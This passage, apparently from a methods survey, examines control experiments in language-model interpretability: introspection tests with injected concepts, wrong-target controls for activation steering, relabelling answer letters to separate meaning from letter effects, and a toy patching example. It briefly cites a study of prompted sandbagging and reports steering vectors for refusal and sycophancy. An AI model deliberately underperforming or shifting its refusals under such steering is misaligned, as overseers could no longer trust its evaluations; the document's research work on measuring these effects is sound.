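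The experiments began with 20 plain questions, each with 750 injections per model. Among the questions a model had answered "no" before injection, only one per model drew a "yes" in more than 3% of trials. Llama said that snakes have eyelids in 11.2% of trials, and Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits in 22.7%. The fruit question was a poor control for Qwen, because steering may have made fruit more prominent whatever the vector represented. When Qwen claimed detection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time.

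Lederman and Mahowald then kept the experimental framing, including the statement that half the trials were controls, but changed what the model had to detect. Without steering, Qwen always answered "no" when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. With steering at layer 30 and the highest strength, 16.3% of its coherent answers were "yes". At the same setting, it answered that it felt hands 29% of the time. These questions are at least as absurd as asking whether penguins live at the North Pole, but they share the detection question's wording and setting.

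The estimate of detection depends heavily on the control question. With plain facts as the control, nearly all of Qwen's 53.9% at layer 30 looks like detection, but only about 25 points remain when the control is the question about hands. The second comparison is rough because the 53.9% is an average over several strengths. The remaining points are still evidence for a response specific to the detection question at that layer, but nothing remained at many other layers. When the prompt showed a conversation with another model and the question was whether *that* model had received an injection, Qwen and Llama answered "yes" about as often as they did about themselves.

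The question about another model was also flawed, because its prompt was much longer. At early layers, Qwen said "yes" far less often about the other model than about itself, and an earlier version of the paper took this as evidence that Qwen has direct access to its own states. Lederman and Mahowald later wrote equally long prompts about Qwen itself and got similarly low rates, so they withdrew that interpretation. A shorter prompt about another model produced many more "yes" answers, though often still fewer than the original question.

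### Uncertainty and the timing of the injection

According to the uncertainty explanation, an injection makes the model less confident in any answer it would have given, so its least certain answers are the first to change. A model may well be less certain about injected thoughts than about arithmetic, because its training text contains little about injected thoughts.

Lederman and Mahowald's control questions give some evidence against the idea that steering simply pushes Qwen towards "yes". Without steering, Qwen wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether household fires can destroy diamonds and whether it remembered earlier conversations. With steering, it answered "yes" 51.5% and 54.0% of the time, respectively. They asked each question only once without steering, so how often Qwen would normally say "yes" is uncertain, but such a push should not have produced so many "no" answers.

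The timing of the injection may cause much of the shift in answers to control questions. In Lindsey's experiment, the vector stayed active while the model read the question and wrote its answer, so it could disturb both directly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector before the question, so it could affect the answer only through information that later positions took from the earlier text. The small shifts on their easy and ambiguous questions fit this explanation, but the shift of up to 25.8 points on confusing questions shows that some disturbance remains. Measuring how much the timing helps would require running the same model and prompts with the vector left on.

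When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt, its detection rate hardly changed at most layers, but it mentioned the injected concept much less often at the later layers. Steering during the answer therefore doesn't produce most of the "yes" answers. However, they still steered the question itself, so the result doesn't show what happens when only the text before the question is steered.

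Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B often detected and injected the difference between their vectors, once in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, the model claimed to detect a concept in both cases. This rules out the explanation that detection depends only on how far a vector points along a single "yes" direction, because reversing the vector would then have reversed the effect. The result could still reflect a loss of confidence, which a disturbance in either direction could cause.

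Some features promote "No" by default and become less active as the injection grows stronger in either direction. Resetting the most important of these features to their no-injection values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Many of these features also respond to negative answers in ordinary text. If they promote "No" in reply to any question, suppressing them would also make "Yes" more likely on unrelated questions, so experiments need control questions even when the circuit is well mapped.

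Models might also detect something unusual without knowing that it is an injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) had models choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and an ordinary trial. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' summary, the models failed to reliably distinguish injections from matched changes to the text. They add that changing the text also changes the activations, so a model might have access to the change and still be wrong about its source.

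### How close the control question should be

A control question should be as close to the detection question as possible while its correct answer remains "no" during the injection. This rules out some of the closest questions. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, and injection raised affirmative answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. The rise cannot be used to measure bias, because something unusual was happening to the model. The question in *Latent Introspection* about whether a concept seems "particularly salient" has the same problem.

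Claims that the model has hands, or that a concept was injected into another model, stay false during the injection and can otherwise closely match the detection question. Researchers should use the same introduction, answer format, prompt length and distance between the injection and the answer for both questions. They should also avoid subjects related to the injected concepts or to the model's most common wrong guesses, as the fruit question shows.

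To match control questions to the detection question on uncertainty, researchers can write many candidate questions, run them without an injection, and keep those with a similar gap between "yes" and "no". They need to repeat this for every model and prompt, because the document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B distinguish the two kinds of trial led Llama 3.3 70B to answer "yes" 97% of the time even without an injection. An equal gap doesn't guarantee equal uncertainty, since one answer may be stable while the other changes with the wording, so several paraphrases of each question are worth checking.

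The set of control questions should include false statements about the model itself, confusing facts, and questions whose correct answer is "yes". Researchers can use the last kind to distinguish a push towards "yes" from a loss of confidence, but only if the model is unsure enough for the answer's probability to move. They should report the shift in logits for each question and setting, because averages can hide large effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the control shift ranged from +1.66 to −0.41 logits but averaged only 0.02 over all eight layers.

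The evidence for detection is the shift on the detection question minus the shift on the closest valid controls. Easy factual questions help catch severe disruption, but a null result on them should not by itself count as evidence that a "yes" is specific to the injection.

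## Checking that the wrong targets do not move

The wrong-target control keeps the prompt the same and changes either the word researchers score or the word they aim the intervention at. It differs from the control questions in the injection experiments, which changed the question but kept the answer "yes".

### A matrix of interventions and readouts

Varying both the intervention and the scored word produces a matrix, with interventions as rows and scored words as columns. For example, in the prompt "sofa lamp river coin vase", where no word repeats, researchers could write the information "the preceding word was vase" into the position of "lamp", "river" or "coin". The look-up heads should then raise the logit of the word at that position. Here are invented lifts for two models, C and D.

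| Model and edited position | Lift of "lamp" | Lift of "river" | Lift of "coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, "lamp" | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| C, "river" | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| C, "coin" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| D, "lamp" | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| D, "river" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D, "coin" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In model C, only the lifts on the diagonal are large, so each edit raises its own word. An edit that raised every word equally would give a uniform row, and a word that rose equally under every edit would give a uniform column. Model D has only these two general effects, and each of its lifts is their sum, a number for the edit (0.6, 0.2 or 0.1) plus a number for the word (0.8, 0.3 or 0.2).

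Even so, "lamp" would pass both checks in model D if researchers looked only at its own row and column. Editing the position of "lamp" raises "lamp" more than any other word, and no other edit raises "lamp" as much. The problem appears only in the rest of the matrix, where editing the position of "coin" raises "lamp" by 0.9 and "coin" by 0.3. A contrast that uses both words in both roles catches it:

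M_ii + M_jj − M_ij − M_ji

Here M_ij is the lift of word j when the intervention targets word i. Row and column effects cancel, as they did in the two-by-two table of prompts and words. For "lamp" and "coin", the contrast is 2.7 in model C (1.35 per word) and 0 in model D.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a simpler summary for text steered towards particular values. It subtracts the effect on the other values from the effect on the intended one, then averages over the intended values. A score of zero means that steering gives no control over any particular value. The averaging is essential because one target alone can look like a success even when the average is zero. In model D, subtracting the mean lift of the other two words gives 0.55 for "lamp", −0.20 for "river" and −0.35 for "coin", which average to zero.

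### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured a matrix of this kind. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours, such as being thorough or admitting uncertainty, at five strengths on up to 96 prompts. Another model then scored every text from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the off-diagonal effects were statistically significant, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. A steering vector could therefore easily beat a random baseline and still change dozens of behaviours it was not meant to affect.

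One pattern, mostly a contrast between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix. In unsteered text the main pattern explained only about 10%, so steering itself makes these behaviours vary together. The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was measured. Some behaviours respond to almost any steering and others to hardly any, and a behaviour that never responds would be useless as a wrong target.

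The effects were also often asymmetric. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Similarity between steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this asymmetry. Even the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the wrong targets move, even when the steering vectors are nearly perpendicular.

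### Choosing the wrong targets

A wrong target should differ from the right one only in the property that the hypothesis is about. For "lamp", a good wrong target meets five conditions:

- It occurs in the prompt as often as "lamp", because an intervention may favour any word in the context.
- It is about as common in ordinary text, because a less certain model may shift towards or away from common words.
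- It starts with a similar logit, because a change of scale moves large logits further.
- It is the same type of word, here a concrete noun that forms a single token.
- The hypothesis does not predict that it will move.

The starting logit is the hardest to match, because the mechanism itself usually gives the right target a higher one. The prompt "sofa lamp river coin vase" avoids this, since no word in it has an earlier pairing that would raise its logit. Using each word equally often as the right and the wrong target cancels differences between the words themselves. Multiple-choice prompts also need a check in which researchers relabel the options.

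Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, used random token sequences as wrong targets. They had found directions that separate true statements from others in the activations of 16 models. To test a direction, they took an unfinished statement such as "The city of Riga is in" and moved the activation at its last token along the direction, once each way. They recorded the change in log-probability for the correct ending, "Latvia", and for a random sequence with the same number of tokens. They then fitted the four changes with

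Δ = β₀ + β₁ × correct + β₂ × positive + β₃ × correct × positive

where "correct" is 1 for the correct ending and "positive" is 1 for a move in the positive direction. β₂ captures what the move does to both endings, and β₃ captures its additional effect on the correct one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided the size of β₃ by the residual standard deviation and pooled the results over 48 combinations of model and dataset. At the strongest dose, the pooled effect ranged from 0.155 to 0.439 for the four kinds of direction they tested.

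This design removes any effect that is equal for all tokens, but a random sequence fails most of the conditions above. Suppose "Latvia" has a probability of 0.5, "Estonia" 0.01 and a random token one in a million. The log-probability of "Latvia" is then 3.9 above that of "Estonia" and 13.1 above that of the random token. Shrinking all the logits by 10% would narrow these gaps by 0.39 and 1.31. If moving one way along a direction sharpens the distribution and moving the other way flattens it, β₃ will differ from zero even when the direction has nothing to do with truth, and using the random token makes this error more than three times as large. A direction that raises the logits of all country names would also appear to have an effect on truth. Comparing with "Estonia" would reduce both errors. The pooled figures also use absolute values, which average above zero even for a direction with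 no effect.

### Concepts that share dimensions

Interventions aimed at different targets may overlap inside the model. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) describe a concept such as animals as a set of residual-stream dimensions whose signs are consistent across the concept's words. They flipped those signs while a model was running and measured the average logit of the concept's words. In Qwen 3.5-4B, flipping the animal dimensions lowered the average logit of animal words by 11.55, while flipping the same number of random dimensions lowered it by 2.24.

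For the wrong-target control, Nalagatla and colleagues flipped the dimensions of a different concept and kept measuring animal words. This seemed to damage the animal words as well, but the two concepts shared about 35% of their dimensions. When they left the shared dimensions alone, the damage fell to 0.34, compared with 0.65 for a random flip of equal size. The pattern was similar for other concepts and in three other models.

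This is good evidence that the dimensions outside the animal set matter little for animal words. It does not show that the original intervention is specific, because flipping the whole set for another concept still lowers the logits of animal words. The control may also have little effect because leaving out the shared dimensions makes it smaller, and Nalagatla and colleagues found that the effect appears only after 200 to 500 dimensions are flipped. A fairer comparison would flip the same number of unshared dimensions for each concept. These figures also cover only the target concept's words, so we can't tell from them whether flipping the animal dimensions lowers the logits of country names too.

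Nalagatla and colleagues built a complete matrix for two classifiers, one for images and one for sounds. Steering towards a class made it the top answer in 100% of cases and made any other class the top answer in 0%. The 0% follows from the 100%, because only one class can be on top. Their ranking of all the classes is more informative, because it shows that steering towards one class also raised its close relatives, such as "tiger" and "tiger cat", and left unrelated classes where they were.

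### Related words that should rise too

The tiger example shows a possible problem with the whole control. An intervention that raises the logit for "lamp" through the word's meaning should probably also raise the logit for "lantern", so if we counted every such rise as a failure, we would reject some correct hypotheses.

Researchers must name the related words before running the experiment. Otherwise they could pass off every side effect as a related meaning, because they can find some connection between almost any two words. They can sort the candidates into words whose logits should rise, words whose logits should stay level and words for which the hypothesis makes no prediction, and leave the last group out of the test.

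Researchers can sometimes also predict how much a related word's logit will rise. Suppose the look-up heads write a multiple of the unembedding vector of "lamp" directly into the final residual stream. The direct effect on "lantern" then depends on how closely its unembedding vector aligns with that of "lamp". If the two vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.3, a rise of 1.4 for "lamp" implies a rise of 0.42 for "lantern". A rise of 1.2 for "lantern" would suggest that the heads promote something broader than the word they looked up. The weak relationship that Ong and colleagues found between similarity and side effects is a reason to estimate the expected rise on separate examples when intervening at earlier layers.

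### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark built around the wrong-target control. It tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent. While the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", researchers replace the part thought to hold the continent with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They then make the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be "French".

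The Cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes, and the Isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. RAVEL averages the two. For Llama2-7B and entities that the methods had not seen in training, the results included these:

| Method | Average of Cause and Isolation |
|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% |
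| Subspace trained to change the intended attribute | 56.5% |
| Subspace also trained to leave the others alone | 60.1% |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would leave every other attribute unchanged. Two of the four methods scored lower than that.

Huang and colleagues also reported the results as a matrix of attributes. When the subspace was trained only to change the intended attribute, replacing the continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. The additional training removed much of this spillover, but country and language remained hard to separate, as did latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble separating these pairs, which suggests that the model itself links them. The additional training used the same attributes as the test, so testing on an attribute left out of training would be a stricter check.

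RAVEL also shows why predictions about related targets need care. A country determines its continent, so if an intervention really made the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, the model should also place Paris in Asia. RAVEL's scoring counts that correct inference as an error.

Later benchmarks have kept the test. *SAEBench* (2025) applies it to sparse autoencoders, and *MIB* (2025) includes it among its tests of interpretability methods. In MIB's results for Gemma-2 2B, replacing the whole activation again failed to isolate the country, while a trained subspace did well in the middle layers. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) follows MIB's version and also reports results from another task, in which the model has to supply the right name. Making no intervention scored 33.3% on cases where the name should have changed and 100% on cases where it should not. A perfect score on wrong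 targets is therefore no evidence that an intervention works unless the right target also moves.

### Moving a computation into another prompt

Quirke, whose clock-time experiment appeared at the start, used wrong-target controls to test whether attention heads carry a computation that works in other prompts. The study separates four kinds of evidence:

1. **Necessity:** removing the head damages the task.
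2. **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's activation.
3. **Ablation reversal:** restoring the head's normal activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model carry out the original one.

To test whether a component is necessary for a task, Quirke takes the damage that removing it does to that task and subtracts the largest damage to any other task. This is stricter than subtracting the average, but the result can still depend on how damage is measured. Removing one Qwen head lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers by 0.258 nats, compared with at most 0.088 on other tasks. But when Quirke counted the correct answers that became wrong, the damage was 9.2% for arithmetic and 10.0% for the worst-affected other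 task.

For transfer, Quirke compares the activation from the source prompt with four alternatives.

| Control | Activation moved into the target prompt | Meaning of an equally large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | From a prompt that asks for the same computation as the target prompt | The patch carries broad context |
| Same answer | From a prompt with the source's answer but another computation | The effect follows the answer |
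| Same prompt | From the target prompt itself | The patching procedure disturbs the model |
| Matched random | A random activation of similar size | The effect follows the size of the change |

Quirke ran the full transfer test in about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of task, and no head passed. In the clock-time case, the same-computation control raised the addition answer more than the activation from the addition prompt did. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also rose, so both versions of the wrong-target control failed.

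Other heads failed in different ways. In Mistral, moving a head's activation between date prompts changed the source answer by only 0.001 nats. In Llama, one head used for comparing numbers moved the source answer the wrong way, by −0.210. Five Llama heads used for properties of digits came closer, raising the source answer by 0.160 nats while the control stayed near zero, but the top answer changed in only 1.3% of prompts. Quirke counts a result as a transfer only if the answer changes. That standard is reasonable for claiming that a head selects the computation, but a head could make a small, specific contribution without meeting it.

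A larger rise was less specific. Quirke found a part of another Qwen head that holds information about choosing the largest or smallest item. Adding it at a later layer raised the source answer by 0.067, 0.127 and 0.222 nats as the strength doubled twice. Same-answer controls could move by a similar amount, so this steady increase was not good evidence on its own. On ten prompts where the candidates were close, the greatest strength changed no answers and hardly moved the scores.

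Quirke's positive controls limit what we can conclude from the failures. Intervening on a direction known to carry a task raised Qwen's success on comparison prompts from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt did not specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke also trained a small transformer three times on addition and subtraction. In one run, moving a direction overrode the requested operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs did not form a compact state that could be moved, so they did not test the method.

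The method can therefore detect some portable states. But the clock-time test required a head's activation to override an explicit instruction in a large model, and no positive control succeeded under those conditions, so the heads may carry a computation that this test cannot detect.

### Any change or the intended change

When a model chooses between a few actions, the wrong targets are the other actions. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a text grid with a key and a locked door. At each step the model reasoned in writing and then chose left, right, up or down.

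Okcu and colleagues intervened on at most the last 12 reasoning tokens. A classifier could use the activations there to predict how settled the model was on an action, with a rank correlation of 0.771. Adding a direction associated with an action made the model choose that action in 3.6% of cases, and adding a random direction of the same length did so just as often. The small effect therefore did not depend on the action the direction was supposed to represent.

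They counted switches to the intended action separately from switches to any action. Replacing the whole state of those tokens with one from another decision changed the action in 25.0% of cases and produced the other decision's action in 20.8%. About five sixths of the changes were therefore to the intended action, compared with the third expected if the model switched at random among the three remaining actions. Skipping an attention or multilayer perceptron block in a single layer changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases without targeting any particular action, so counting every change as a success would have made skipping a block look more effective than replacing the state.

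The swap still carries everything in those 12 tokens, so it has the same weakness as Quirke's clock-time patch. The failure of the smaller edits is also hard to interpret, because Okcu and colleagues had no direction known to control this model's actions. The actions were easy to change through the text. Adding a sentence that recommended the model's second choice switched the action in 62.5% of cases even when the model gave its first choice a probability of at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the action in 9.6% of cases across all confidence levels.

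## Changing the answer labels to see what the effect follows

The wrong-target control does not distinguish an answer from the token that expresses it. Multiple-choice tests separate the two, because "C" can stand for any answer. Researchers can therefore run a complementary test that keeps the answer the same and changes its letter.

### Three explanations for a rise in "C"

Suppose researchers build a steering vector from prompts that ask whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, and always label these answers A, B and C in that order. The vector is meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected", and it raises the logit of "C". It may have changed the model's judgement, or it may have favoured the letter C or the third answer in the list. If the test prompts have the same layout, the rise is consistent with all three explanations.

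Changing the labels so that A means "expected", B means "taboo" and C means "normal" can distinguish a change of judgement from a push towards a letter. A change of judgement should now raise "A", while a push towards the letter should still raise "C". Researchers also have to print the options in a different order to separate the effect of the letter from that of its row. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports this limitation in its own design, which kept each letter in its row and so could not distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position.

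The usual way of building steering vectors makes the answer letter a plausible cause of their effect. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) used pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the final "A" or "B", and found that the activations always separated by letter. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) randomised which letter marked the intended behaviour, but the vectors still often worked better when the intended answer had one particular letter, and the favoured letter varied between datasets. Vectors therefore need to be tested for a letter effect even if the letters were balanced during construction.

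### Freezing the vector and reassigning the letters

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a procedure called Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation. Their main dataset, NormBank, contains behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. They applied contrastive activation addition to pairs of such contexts, using the activation just before the answer. This gave three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, normal to expected) for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

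They then fixed the vector, layer, position and strength, and ran new pairs under all six assignments of letters to meanings. Each run gave two measurements:

- The meaning effect is the lift of the letter that now stands for the intended answer, minus the lift of the letter that now stands for the opposite one.
- The letter effect is the same difference for the letters that stood for those answers when the vector was built.

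Some assignments might be more sensitive to any disturbance, so Gao and colleagues subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of equal length under the same assignment. The table shows the results in nats.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Letter effect | Meaning effect | Letter minus meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 0.00 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 |
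| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | 4.04 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 3.00 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 3.17 |

The two effects are identical by definition under the original assignment, so the 4.63 doesn't distinguish between the explanations. In the third row, the original letters still gain 3.07, while the intended meaning loses 0.97.

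Averaging over the six assignments shows how much each explanation contributes. If the vector moved each letter by a fixed amount, the average meaning effect would be zero, because every ordered pair of letters stands for the intended and opposite answers exactly once. The actual average is 1.02. Likewise, if the vector moved only meanings, the average letter effect would be zero, but it is 3.60. The two averages add up to within 0.02 of the original effect of 4.63, so a little over a fifth of that effect followed the meaning and the rest followed the letter or its row.

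### Separating the letter from the row

Gao and colleagues next combined the six assignments with six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), which gave 108 conditions. They matched the symbols by position, so "Z" and "3" took the role of "C".

A model that can't use the new key has no way to show an effect on meaning. They therefore asked each unsteered model nine questions about each key, such as which symbol means "taboo", and required at least 80% correct answers and a preference for the right symbol each time. Of 72 combinations of model, assignment and symbol set, 62 passed. These are the average effects, without the adjustment for random vectors:

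| Model | Meaning | Symbol | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The symbol mattered more than the row in every model, and more than the meaning in every model except Qwen. The effect was much weaker with new symbols. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. A push towards an abstract "third option" would have stayed the same size with any symbols, so most of the effect depends on the letters themselves.

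A model can know which symbol stands for which meaning and still misclassify a context. The unsteered models classified only about half of the contexts correctly, where guessing would get a third right. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 309 pairs that a model got right under all six assignments. The symbol effect was still larger than the meaning effect, by 0.43.

### The part of the vector that moves the letters

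The letter effect fell by 98% when Gao and colleagues took the vector from the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options. The meaning effect was small at both positions, so taking the vector earlier removed most of the letter effect but did not give control over the judgement. With all vectors scaled to the same length, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect halfway through the models, but smaller three quarters of the way through.

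Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) offer an explanation in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They trained classifiers on the activations of two other models and then reassigned the letters. Just after the last option, the classifiers could still identify the position of the winning answer but not its new letter. They could identify the letter only near the point where the model had to reply. Patching the activations that the classifiers relied on also affected the answer only at the final token before the reply. A vector taken at that token therefore probably contains the letter. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), three features that detect medical content were inactive at the corresponding token in all 60 cases examined.

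To find the part of the vector responsible, Gao and colleagues computed a gradient for each pair of letters on a set of training prompts, which gives the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases one letter's logit relative to the other's. They scaled the gradients to equal length, stacked them in a matrix, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that best summarise them. They kept the smallest set of 2, 4, 8 or 16 directions that captured 90% of the squared length of gradients from separate prompts, which was between 4 and 16 directions depending on the model. They then split each steering vector into a part within the space spanned by these directions and a remainder perpendicular to it.

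The part within that space had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The remainder kept 1.0%, and scaling it up to the full vector's length made little difference.

This split partly follows from the construction. The remainder is perpendicular to the directions that move the letters most, so it can do little as long as the logits respond roughly linearly. The result shows that the effect is concentrated in a small part of the vector. It is not separate evidence for letters over meanings, because an effect on meaning would also have to reach the output through the letters' logits. Random vectors in the same space, of the same length as the effective part, are a more informative control. They disturbed the choice between options almost as much, but had a letter effect of 0.009 on a probability scale, compared with 0.207, so the vector's direction within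 that space matters. That direction overlaps only partly with the output tokens, since the difference between the letters' unembedding vectors, at equal length, produced 71% of the full vector's letter effect.

### Tasks where meaning had the larger effect

The result does not hold for every model and task. MNLI is a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, the letter effect averaged over the four models exceeded the meaning effect in all five new assignments, by 0.53 to 2.55 nats. But for Qwen, the meaning effect was larger in all five, by an average of 1.97 nats. Mistral's unsteered accuracy was only 36% to 45%, so its meaning effect may be small because it does the task poorly.

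On Social Chemistry 101, where the model classifies actions as bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect was positive and larger than the letter effect in all five new assignments. The reversal could come from a difference between tasks, but the choice of layer may also explain it. In three of the four models, these vectors came from about halfway through the layers, where meaning also had the larger effect on NormBank.

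### Labels that coincide with success

Using words instead of letters doesn't solve the problem if one word always accompanies success. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that answered "entailment" to every problem in a logic test, so it was right whenever the conclusion followed and wrong whenever there was a contradiction. They built a vector from the difference between its successes and failures, which was also the difference between the two labels.

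The vector raised accuracy to 100% when applied only to the problems the model had failed. On problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because 298 of 500 answers changed to "contradiction". On three other benchmarks, adding a constant to that label's logit gave the same accuracy as steering. Steering only while the model wrote out its reasoning corrected no errors. This is good evidence that the vector, at the strength used, pushed the model towards a label. It is less clear whether a weaker push would have avoided the damage. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength avoided it, but their table lists perfect accuracy at three lower strengths.

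A vector's effect can also depend on which answer the model already prefers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector to favour correct answers in a Gemma model, but it favoured wrong answers on questions where the model already gave those a higher probability. A change of logit scale could produce the same pattern. Reassigning the letters would not reveal a scale change, because the model's preference moves with the answer's meaning.

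### Multiple choice and free text

A model may behave differently when it writes its own answer than when it chooses between given ones in a multiple-choice test. Panickssery and colleagues reported that their vectors changed free-text answers for all seven behaviours they tested, as judged by GPT-4. Gao and colleagues retested three of these behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Three other language models scored 918 answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median of their scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores on a sample of 180.

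| Behaviour | Model | Multiple choice (nats) | Free text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |

The refusal vectors strongly raised the refusing option in multiple choice but did not make either model refuse more in free text. In the smaller model, the sycophancy vector had a clear effect in free text that multiple choice alone would have missed. Among the free-text effects, only 2.72 and 1.74 were statistically distinguishable from zero. Swapping A and B left the multiple-choice effect for refusal at about its original size, so the letters do not explain it. A vector can therefore pass the relabelling test without changing what the model writes.

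Raj also used a judge model to score free text from four models on a scale from 0 to 4. Sycophancy rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Positive steering did not increase refusal, and hallucination rose slightly with both positive and negative steering. In both studies, sycophancy increased and refusal did not, but the hallucination results differed. Raj did not check the judge model's scores against human scores.

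### Keeping letters and meanings apart

Gao and colleagues also built vectors under all six assignments, averaged them and rescaled the result to the original length. Before this balancing, the symbol effect exceeded the meaning effect by 0.58, averaged over the 108 conditions and four models. With the balanced vector, the meaning effect was larger by 0.96, although Mistral still slightly favoured the symbol. The effect under the original assignment fell from 4.62 to 1.26, while the effect on answers written out as words rose from 2.85 to 3.91. These tests used the same six assignments as the construction, so testing on new symbols and free text would be a stricter check.

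The practical rule is to let every meaning appear with every letter, both when building the vector and when scoring the answers:

1. Build the vector from equal numbers of examples under each assignment. For a claim about free text, build it from written responses where possible. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers taking the activation before the response, at its last token, or as an average over all its tokens.
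2. Freeze the vector, layer and strength, then test every assignment, with the row order varied separately and at least one set of symbols that played no part in the construction.
3. Confirm that the unsteered model understands each key. Include questions it already answers correctly with the opposite label, and questions where the intended answer starts out less likely.
4. Score the symbol that currently carries the intended meaning, average over the assignments, and report the letter and row effects alongside.
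5. Score free text separately before claiming a change in behaviour, and check a sample of the judge's scores against human ones.

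## When the effect is specific but comes from another route

An intervention can pass every control described so far and still not use the model's normal mechanism. It might raise the logit for "lamp" but not "coin", do so only when "lamp" has followed "vase", and outperform other perturbations of the same size. These controls all compare outputs, and the same output can come from a route that the model never takes when it processes ordinary text.

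### A patch through two idle units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a minimal example. Their network has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first also holds x, but it is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but stays at zero for every input.

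In terms of the running example, let x be 1 if "lamp" followed "vase" and −1 if "river" did, so that a positive y favours "lamp". Researchers run the network on a source prompt with x = 1 and patch its activations into a run on a target prompt with x = −1. Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it:

patched h = target h + (p_source − p_target) × v

Here v is a vector of length one, and p is the dot product of each activation with v.

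| What the patch replaces | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Unit 1 | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Unit 2 | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 together | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Unit 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the halfway direction reverses the output just as patching unit 3 does. The value along this direction differs between the two runs because of unit 1, and changing it affects the output because of unit 2. The patch works by giving unit 2 a value it never has in an ordinary run, while unit 3 still holds the old signal.

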